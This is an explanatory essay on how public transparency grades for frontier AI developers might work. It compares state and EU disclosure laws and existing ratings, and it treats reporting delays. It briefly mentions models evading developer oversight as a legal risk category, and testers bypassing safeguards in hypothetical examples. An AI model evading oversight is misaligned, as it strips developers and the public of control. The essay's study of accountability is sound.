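# Graded transparency labels for frontier AI developers: how they could work and whether they inform anyone

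## What would a transparency label for AI developers grade?

A graded transparency label is a short public mark, such as a letter or a row of stars. It would place each major developer of artificial intelligence (AI) in one of a few ordered tiers according to how promptly and fully the company publishes safety information about its models. Because the label would grade only disclosure, a company with dangerous products could still earn an "A", which a buyer could easily mistake for a safety rating. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have all written disclosure rules for the largest developers, but none of these rules provides for a public grade.

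### The companies, their documents and the people who check them

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Lawmakers need a more precise test, so they use the amount of computation in training. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds.

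The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of that computing power, 10^25 operations, and presumes that models above it pose "systemic risk". In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would bear the duties for such models. If they are right, a label would grade perhaps a dozen companies.

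These companies publish most of their safety information in two kinds of document. A system card, which some developers call a model card, describes the tests the developer ran on one model, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a company's standing policy on how it tests all its models for severe risks and what it does when one crosses a threshold. If a system card reports that a model can guide a novice through part of a dangerous laboratory procedure, the framework should contain the rule for what happens next, such as tighter security or a delayed release.

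An index, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index that academic researchers compile, is a published score or ranking built from many separate questions, usually with a long supporting report. A label condenses information further. For example, the energy label on a European refrigerator reduces a set of measurements to a letter from A to G, which a shopper can use without knowing how the laboratory took them.

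Labels and indices both depend on who checks the underlying claims. Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with nerve agents. That figure is a self-report, because nobody outside the company has checked it. A research group might read the card, see that it gives a refusal rate and describes the test, and award a point for each. This is outside scoring, and it relies mainly on what the developer chose to publish. In an audit, an independent party would obtain the test logs, rerun some of the requests and perhaps find that the true rate was 91 percent.

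### A good report about a bad product

A hypothetical developer, Halden, publishes a complete and accurate system card on the day it releases a new model. According to the card, outside testers got past the model's safeguards against weapons questions in 31 of 50 attempts, most of them in under an hour. It also discloses that several hundred employees can copy the model's weights (the files that hold what the model has learned), and that Halden's monitoring software missed half of the misuse attempts its own staff planted.

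The information Halden has published is true, but the model is not safe. A label that grades promptness and completeness would put Halden in the top tier, and that grade would be correct by those criteria.

A hypothetical competitor, Brightwater, releases a similar model with a system card that matches Halden's in length and headings and is also published on time. The card reports 3 successful attacks out of 50, but the testers' logs show 31. A scorer who works only from public documents cannot see the logs and would give both companies the same tier. A reader who took the grade as a sign of accuracy would be wrong about Brightwater, and one who compared the two cards would conclude that Brightwater had the safer model. A third company, Corrie, has strong safeguards and the safest product of the three, but it gets the bottom tier because it publishes only one page about those safeguards.

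The grade could also include safety, but this would penalize Halden for weak safeguards that the scorer knows about only because Halden reported them. Brightwater, despite its false figure, would then outrank Halden, and Halden would have a reason to publish less next time. A grade for disclosure alone avoids this penalty on candor, but only if readers understand that it measures nothing else.

Even so, disclosure is useful. A customer can decline Halden's model because of what is on its card, and an auditor can test Brightwater's claim of 3 in 50 because Brightwater put it in writing. Corrie's single page gives them little to work with. Outsiders can check a developer's figures only once they are published, and they need accurate figures to judge safety. A label can reward publication without establishing that the figures are accurate or that the model is safe.

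### Who would use a label

The first argument for a label is that the existing documents are hard to use. System cards can run to hundreds of pages, and they are written by the company selling the model. Developers choose their own headings, tests and levels of detail, so a reader who wants to know whether two companies tested for the same risk may have to search both documents and still find no comparable figures. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported in a way that was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.

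Three months before SB 53 became law, a group of academics whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) described "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and argued that greater transparency could help consumers, the public and future policymakers make better-informed decisions. They said this benefit depended on a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information and someone independent can check their safety claims. A label based on outside scoring would support the publishing part of this approach.

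The likely readers want different things from a grade. Someone choosing a chatbot might use it to pick between two assistants that seem equally good. A bank that plans to build customer service on a developer's model has more leverage, so it could refuse suppliers below a certain tier or use a low grade as a reason to demand the missing test results before signing. A regulator with a small staff could use grades to decide whose documents to read first. Journalists would look for changes in grade, since a company that drops a tier after a major release has left something out or published it late, and a reporter can ask what was missing or delayed.

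Investors might treat a low tier as a sign of legal exposure, though the fines would matter little to them. SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Investors who cared about the grade would more likely care about what late or thin reporting implies about how the company is run.

The bank can ask for documents under a confidentiality agreement and the regulator may receive them by law, but the person choosing a chatbot has only what is public. How much is public increasingly depends on statute.

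### What the law already requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A company can therefore comply with SB 53 without publishing anything about biased answers, privacy or bad medical advice, which may be what ordinary users most want to know about.

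Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. It has to describe, among other things:

- how the company sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- what mitigations it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- how it secures the weights of unreleased models
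- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- how it manages the risks of its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report. Smaller companies need only provide a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took under their framework. They may put all of this in a system card. The statute sets no template or minimum level of detail for the summaries, so two compliant cards can be hard to compare. Developers may also redact material to protect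 trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the original for five years.

Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office. Both kinds of report are exempt from the public records law. The public will see only an annual summary of incidents that omits company names, so an outside scorer could not use it to grade individual developers.

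Besides requiring publication, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer that breaks its own framework also faces a civil penalty. The Attorney General could therefore sue Brightwater over its false figure. Halden would probably be safe from a lawsuit, because the statute sets no maximum level of risk. Halden could release a weakly protected model and report the fact, as long as its own framework allowed the release.

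New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, in the New York State Senate's text, repeats SB 53's list of framework topics and its contents for transparency reports almost word for word, but it requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. They must also send summaries of internal-use risk to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every quarter, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. Incident reports go to the same office, on a much shorter deadline than California's. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public disclosure, as they are in California.

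New York also requires large developers to register by filing a statement of their business names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. The filing portal opened on November 10, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The list will be a kind of official public mark, but companies get on it by supplying corporate details, so being listed shows nothing about the quality of their safety reporting. The office may also consider further publication requirements by regulation, which might one day include a common format.

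Both state laws face some risk from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

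In the EU, the AI Act imposes binding duties, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with them. The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The *Overview* gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them, including by ordering a recall, and August 2, 2027 as the compliance deadline for models released before the duties began.

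Companies that sign the code's Safety and Security chapter must give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and, for each model with systemic risk, a Model Report. The report goes well beyond the summaries the two states require. It must contain a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, all the test results relevant to those risks, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Signatories also promise to proceed with a model only if they have found its risks acceptable under criteria they set and justify in advance. Halden would have a harder time here than in California, because it would have to explain to a regulator why its model's risks are acceptable when 31 of 50 attacks succeeded.

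The public gets much less than the AI Office, which holds the full Model Report. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They need not publish a Model Report summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. An outside scorer in Europe would therefore be grading a summary, or the absence of one.

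## Which public ratings of AI developers exist, and how do they reach a grade?

None of these laws provides for a grade, so the existing ratings come from academics and nonprofits. Some count what a company discloses, some ask experts to judge its safety practices as a whole, and others score its safety framework line by line. A company can do well in one scheme and poorly in another.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

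A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, on which companies build other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 developers of these models on 100 indicators. Each indicator is worth one point, so a company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data, human labor and computing power. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use the model and what the company does once the model is on the market. A modest share of the indicators concern safety. Ten fall under risks and mitigations, and a few elsewhere cover matters such as incident reporting. By comparison, twelve are about how the company acquired its data. A developer earns one point for naming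 the outside parties it hired to evaluate a model's risks, the same as for disclosing how much water it used in training.

Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. The team made several indicators stricter for 2025. In earlier editions a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it specifically optimized. To get credit for a risk evaluation that outsiders can reproduce, it must release the code and prompts. A company that trains its model on rented computers and doesn't know how much energy they used can still earn a point by saying so and naming the supplier that has the figure.

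Even this index awards a few points for conduct. A developer earns the "open weights" point only by releasing its model's weights, so one that keeps them secret for security reasons doesn't get the point, even if it is candid about the decision. Developers also earn a point for running a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report flaws.

The team contacted 23 companies in April 2025, and seven agreed to write reports covering all 100 indicators: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team then chose six more that it thought too important to leave out (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) and prepared their reports itself. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined and received no score. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

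The seven participants had four weeks to write their reports, with up to two more on request. For the other six companies, the researchers searched company websites, model cards, papers and reports to regulators. They also ran an AI agent over the same kinds of sources. On average, it found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8. People still had to check the agent's findings, some of which only looked relevant.

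Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company, including those that had not taken part, received its draft scores and had a week to respond initially. Many then exchanged long email threads with the team or met with it. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators on average, and the average score rose by 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Without this stage, the published scores would have been much lower, partly because of the scorers' own mistakes.

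The team publishes the completed reports along with the scores, so readers can check individual points. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, Anthropic gets a point for naming the software that collects web pages for training and explaining how site owners can opt out. It gets no point for the next indicator, on the main sources of user data in its training set. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), shows the totals as charts, and the latest edition it lists is from December 2025.

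The mean score was 40.69, down from the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14. Most of the others scored between 26 and 46, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies scored lowest on disclosing what goes into a model, where OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each earned at most 3 of 34 points. Companies reported plenty of test results but gave outsiders little of what they would need to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, which readers need to know to judge whether the model had already seen the answers.

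Based on the published figures, the seven companies that wrote their own reports scored about 54 on average, and the six whose reports the team prepared scored about 25. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in. A company that writes its own report can include information it has never disclosed before, whereas the team could credit only what it found.

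However, the two groups also differed in other ways. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, raised the average of the first group, whose other four members averaged only about 37. Anthropic, whose report the team prepared, scored 46, higher than any of those four. xAI and Midjourney might have scored badly whoever wrote their reports. Taking part probably helps, but a simple comparison of averages cannot show by how much.

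Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google, one of the 13 companies scored, in October 2025. According to a note in the paper, the team had finalized the scores by then and a colleague reviewed his contributions. An official label would need a rule for raters who take jobs at companies they rate.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades a much wider range of things. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. FLI chose them by their standing on a public leaderboard of models, their continued investment and their location, since it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It groups 37 indicators into six domains:

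- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, and bug bounties
- Current Harms (9): results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, serious incidents and military use
- Safety Frameworks (4): how the company's standing policy identifies, measures, treats and governs risk
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities
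- Governance & Accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers
- Information Sharing (10): technical disclosures, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and positions on regulation.

FLI's staff collected evidence until June 3, 2026, from company documents, benchmark results and news coverage, including investigative reporting on practices that companies had not disclosed. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on subjects such as whistleblowing and the independence of outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Companies can put their case in the survey, but FLI's published method, unlike the Transparency Index's, has no later stage at which they can challenge draft grades.

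Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies. Each received evidence sheets for the domains that matched their expertise and gave every company a letter grade for each domain, against an absolute standard. FLI set no fixed weights for the indicators, so reviewers could differ on whether the absence of outside testing was decisive or minor. FLI converted the letters to grade points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. FLI keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between an A and an F.

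| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Information Sharing | Current Harms | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | C- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
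| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, although Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Survey answers gave the reviewers more to credit, and answering is also one of the Information Sharing indicators. As with the Transparency Index, a company does better if it cooperates with its graders.

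A small difference in score can also change the letter grade. In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+. In the summer edition it scored 2.28, a C. Between editions, the institute added two indicators on harms and a new reviewer, either of which could account for the 0.03 change. A reader who saw only the letters would think OpenAI had got worse.

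### What the overall letter mixes together

Every company except Meta got a higher grade for Information Sharing than overall, and Meta got a D+ for both. Information Sharing was the only domain in which Mistral avoided an F. Readers who see only Anthropic's overall C+ would not know that it got a B+ for Information Sharing and a D+ for its preparations for controlling far more capable systems.

The overall ranking can also mislead a customer who cares mainly about one domain, such as a company's record on harm. Meta finished two places above Alibaba Cloud because it did better on risk assessment, frameworks, governance and information sharing. But on Current Harms, the domain that covers benchmark results and serious incidents, Alibaba Cloud got a C- and Meta a D-.

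The overall letter grade depends partly on judgments of conduct. The reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", and FLI treats several companies' retreat from promises to pause development as a failing in its report. A company could disclose either of these promptly and in full and still lose marks for the conduct. That may be proper in a safety index, but Halden, with its honest system card and weak safeguards, would face the same penalty on candor.

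Using the Information Sharing grade alone would not solve this, because that domain also measures more than disclosure. Some of its ten indicators cover publication, such as whether a company releases its system prompts (the standing instructions that steer a chatbot) or a description of how it wants its models to behave. Others credit a company for signing the EU code, for adhering to the safety commitments that developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, or for endorsing a statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe. Another assesses the company's lobbying on safety laws. A developer that published everything about its models could still lose credit for opposing the prohibition, even though most readers would take "Information Sharing" to mean openness.

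None of the ten measures whether a developer published a complete system card by the day it released the model. Some of the closest indicators are in the Risk Assessment domain, where the reviewers consider how openly companies explain their methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities in tests. To get a safety disclosure grade from this index, someone would have to take indicators from several domains and rescore them.

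FLI says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true, so it would probably accept Brightwater's false figure. It also says it left out some important practices, such as how much companies spend on protecting their weights, because companies rarely publish this information.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral, the only European company in the index, came last. It objected that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a story by the news agency AFP carried by NDTV. Mistral develops open models, which users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" and that the company did not respond to the survey.

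Tegmark's answer may explain why the reviewers had little evidence from Mistral, but it doesn't address the complaint, which is fair for some indicators. One measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once the weights are on someone else's computer. The three Chinese developers in the index also produce open models, and none of them ranked higher than fifth.

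But most of what Mistral lacked is unrelated to how it releases its models. FLI's first recommendation was that it publish a safety framework and explain its governance, which an open developer can do as easily as a closed one. Mistral had already promised a framework in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists it among six companies that had not kept that promise.

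The Transparency Index is also some evidence against the objection. Open developers tend to score higher on it because they disclose more about how they built their models. Mistral was among the bottom three and earned no points on the 34 indicators about what went into its model, but the model assessed, Mistral Medium 3, was not one of its open models, so openness could not have been the reason.

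### Grading safety frameworks

The idea of giving safety frameworks a letter grade goes back to 2024, when only four companies had published a framework and 13 others had promised to. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed seven criteria and 21 indicators for grading them. The criteria fall into three groups: effectiveness (whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it), adherence (whether the company is likely to follow it), and assurance (whether outsiders can judge the first two).

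Credibility, for example, is one of the effectiveness criteria. To grade it, an assessor would ask whether the framework clearly explains how its measures would keep risk down, whether evidence supports that explanation and whether relevant experts find it convincing. Another criterion, robustness, covers safety margins, backup measures, stress tests and regular revision.

Each criterion gets one of six grades, from A for "gold standard" to F for "substandard". The rubric offers three ways to assign them. Outside researchers could fill in a survey. They could also grade the frameworks, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise their grades, which is called a Delphi study. Or a third party with access to confidential information and key staff could carry out an audit.

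*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes a rubric but does not grade any actual companies. It acknowledges that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that assessors may struggle to tell six levels apart, and that the criteria all count equally even though they are probably not equally important.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management, has since graded real frameworks in much finer detail. Stelling and colleagues, who did the grading, drew on the rubric to describe what a good framework contains, but took their criteria mainly from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They assessed 12 companies' frameworks as of October 2025 against 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions that count equally: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

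One criterion, for instance, is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, at least in words. A framework scores 0 percent if it doesn't mention the subject, 10 if it barely does, and 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 as the treatment becomes more thorough. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The team published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggested improvements, but its published process doesn't include a step for the companies to reply.

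The assessors ignored system cards and research papers, which SaferAI had used in an earlier version of its ratings. They reasoned that a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a system card may describe something the company did once. Large companies also publish more, which could inflate their scores.

The scores were low. In the revised version of the study, Anthropic led with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18, xAI and Nvidia 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, write its framework, but readers may still wonder whether this contributed to G42's third place.

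No company passed 50 percent in any dimension. None stated in numbers the most risk it was willing to impose on society, or committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk it had not yet thought of. Companies could have scored much higher by adopting one another's provisions, since a framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent.

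These percentages measure what companies have promised in writing. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company can earn credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is far too high, or for promising an audit even if it picks a weak auditor. A company may also fail to do what it promised, as when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. A company with good internal practices but a thin document will score worse than it deserves.

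The scores are also out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had assessed, and SaferAI updated its online ratings in July, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Different graders, different results

FLI's Safety Frameworks domain offers a rare comparison of two graders on nearly the same material, because FLI used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence but had its own reviewers assign the grades. They gave Anthropic a B- and OpenAI a C+, whereas SaferAI had given them 34 and 33 percent, which would be failing marks in most schools. Some of the difference could come from the frameworks themselves, since FLI looked at later versions, which it found fuller than before but weaker on pausing development. I expect the choice of scale matters more. SaferAI bases its 100 percent on an ideal borrowed from industries that have had decades to develop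 their methods, while FLI's reviewers decided for themselves what deserved a B.

The order of the companies changes too. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's assessment but well behind it in FLI's overall grades. In AI Lab Watch, a rating by researcher Zach Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025, Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to what each rating covers. Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on modeling threats and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to discretion. Ratings that also count research and model cards favor Google DeepMind.

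OpenAI's rank also differs between the two indexes. It came second of nine in FLI's index, but second to last in the Transparency Index among the six companies scored in all three editions. Both results could be right, because OpenAI does a lot of safety testing and says very little about its training data.

Of these ratings, the Future of Life Institute's comes closest to looking like a label. It uses letter grades familiar from American schools and prints them on a two-page summary that a buyer could read in a minute. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the grades do not certify how safely individual models perform, and judged them more useful for assessing how a supplier governs itself than for ranking products, but a buyer can't tell this from the letters alone. Numerical scores are harder to misread in this way, but only because they mean so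 little without an explanation. A shopper would probably take Anthropic's 46 in the Transparency Index and 34 percent from SaferAI for bad marks, although the first is above average and the second is the best in the field.

| Scheme | What it measures | Evidence | Form of result | Could a user read it as a label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues: Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure in general, with safety a small part | Reports by the companies, or by the team from public sources | Score out of 100 | Only with the average beside it, and not as a grade for safety disclosure |
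| Future of Life Institute: overall grade | Safety practices, conduct and disclosure together | Public documents, benchmarks, news coverage and a company survey | Letter from A+ to F | Yes, but as a verdict on the company's safety |
| Future of Life Institute: Information Sharing grade | Disclosure, voluntary commitments and policy positions | The same | Letter from A+ to F | Yes, though it would overstate how much the grade depends on disclosure |
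| *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* | Quality of a safety framework | Expert surveys, Delphi studies or audits | Letter from A to F for each criterion | Not yet, because the proposal graded no companies |
| Stelling and colleagues: SaferAI's assessment | Commitments written into a safety framework | The text of the framework alone | Percentage | Hardly, since the best score looks like a fail |

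## How can late or outdated disclosure be measured?

The simplest measure of timeliness is lag, the number of days from a model's release to the publication of its safety report. The dates can be hard to establish because companies release models in stages and edit their reports after publishing them. Even a lag of zero shows only that the report was available on release day, since the company may change the model the following week.

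### When does the clock start?

Suppose Halden, the hypothetical company with the honest system card, builds another model. Its engineers start using it on January 12, and twenty chosen customers get a preview on March 2. On March 23, Halden publishes the system card and gives paying subscribers access. It opens the model to everyone on April 20.

| Event that counts as release | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
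| Internal use | January 12 | 70 days |
| Limited preview | March 2 | 21 days |
| Paid access | March 23 | 0 days |
| General availability | April 20 | −28 days |

Halden is ten weeks late or four weeks early, depending on which event is chosen. One reason to choose the earliest, the start of internal use, is that some risks begin well before customers have access. A thief could copy the weights, or the model could get around the company's oversight while working on internal code. But outsiders rarely learn when internal use began, so a scorer could use that date only if the company disclosed it. General availability is easy to observe, but a company could delay its report for months by continuing to call a product a "preview" when it already has thousands of users.

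Under SB 53, the delay in this example runs from the limited preview, so Halden's card would be 21 days late. AGORA's copy of the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The preview qualifies regardless of whether anyone pays or how many customers there are.

California's definition leaves out access that a third party gets mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Some such exception is necessary, because outside testers need the model before anyone can report their findings. But almost any "experimental" release brings in feedback, so a company could use the exception as an excuse and describe the whole release as an evaluation. A label could adopt the definition and close this gap by counting any release in which outsiders use the model for their own work.

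### Late, missing and undated reports

The 2025 release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much depends on these choices. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), announced the release of an "experimental" version on March 25 and called it the company's most intelligent model. Google had still not published a model card by April 9, when Fortune (2025) reported that a company spokesperson had described one as "forthcoming" on April 2 and had said that Google tested the model before releasing it. If so, Google already had some results it could have published.

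The original version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16, which makes the lag 22 days. Google could have argued for a shorter one. Gülen (2025) reports in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that the company publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, and the card's title refers to the "preview" that followed the experimental version. In the card, Google promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. The series was therefore not yet generally available on April 16, and a scorer who measured the lag from general availability would have counted the card as early.

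Later edits can also obscure the publication date. A newer version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives only the date of its last update, May 9. A scorer who used that date would calculate a lag of 45 days, more than twice the true lag. To find the true lag, the scorer would need the copy of the April version that survives on another website.

The opening paragraph also changed. In the April version, Google promised separate reports on its tests for dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". The May paragraph omits this promise. Google may have fulfilled it or moved it elsewhere, but someone who had only the May version would not know that Google had made it.

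Google's dates for 2026 have the same drawback, because Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists when the company last updated each card rather than when it first published it. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, is dated February 19. Google must have first published it by then, so the date gives only the maximum lag. If Google released the model on February 19 or later, the card was on time. If it released the model earlier, the list doesn't show whether the card was on time.

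| Model | Release | Safety report | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Early 2025 | System card, weeks later | Late by some weeks, according to Fortune |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 (experimental) | Model card, April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | No model card at release | Missing at release |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not given in Google's list | Card updated February 19, 2026 | Unknown from the list |
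| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Not given in Google's list | Card updated May 19, 2026 | Unknown from the list |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not given in Google's list | Card updated July 21, 2026 | Unknown from the list |

The unknown entries are not evidence that Google was late or on time in 2026. A scorer could avoid such entries by saving a copy of each developer's website on release day, and developers could help by printing the first publication date next to the date of the latest update.

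Scorers need a separate rule for missing reports, because they can't calculate a lag without a publication date. Gemini 2.5 Pro still had no report on April 9, 2025. If a scorer left such models out of a company's average, the company would do better by never publishing than by publishing late. It would be fairer to record Gemini 2.5 Pro as "at least 15 days" late on that date and keep counting.

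### What the legal deadlines allow

SB 53 requires developers to publish the transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the permitted lag is zero. A 22-day delay like Google's would break that rule today if the model was above the law's computing threshold.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets a more flexible deadline, but for reporting to the AI Office rather than to the public. A signatory must submit its full Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and whether the model materially changes the wider risk landscape. If the code had existed and Google's card had been a Model Report, the card would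 have missed even the extended deadline by a day, since 15 business days is normally 21 calendar days.

| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | Public, by deployment | To the AI Office by market placement, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Report after a change to the model | Public, by deployment of a "substantially modified" version | Before a deliberate change reaches the market, if the change calls for an update |
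| Regular refresh of the report | None | Every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions |
| Change to the safety framework | Public within 30 days, with a justification | To the AI Office within five business days, with a change log |
| Review of the framework | At least once a year | At least once a year |

The public cannot check most of the dates in the right-hand column. The code sets no deadline for the public summaries, so a company could meet every deadline it has with the AI Office while its customers see nothing. An outside scorer could use the European deadlines only if the AI Office published the date it received each report, which it could presumably do without revealing the reports' contents.

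Both regimes also have to define how much a model must change before its report needs replacing. SB 53 leaves much of this to large developers, whose own frameworks describe how they decide that a model is "substantially modified" enough to require a new report. A company that sets a high threshold would face fewer deadlines and so have fewer chances to be late. The EU code gives more guidance. A company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined", for example by further training, access to new tools, a serious incident or a better testing method.

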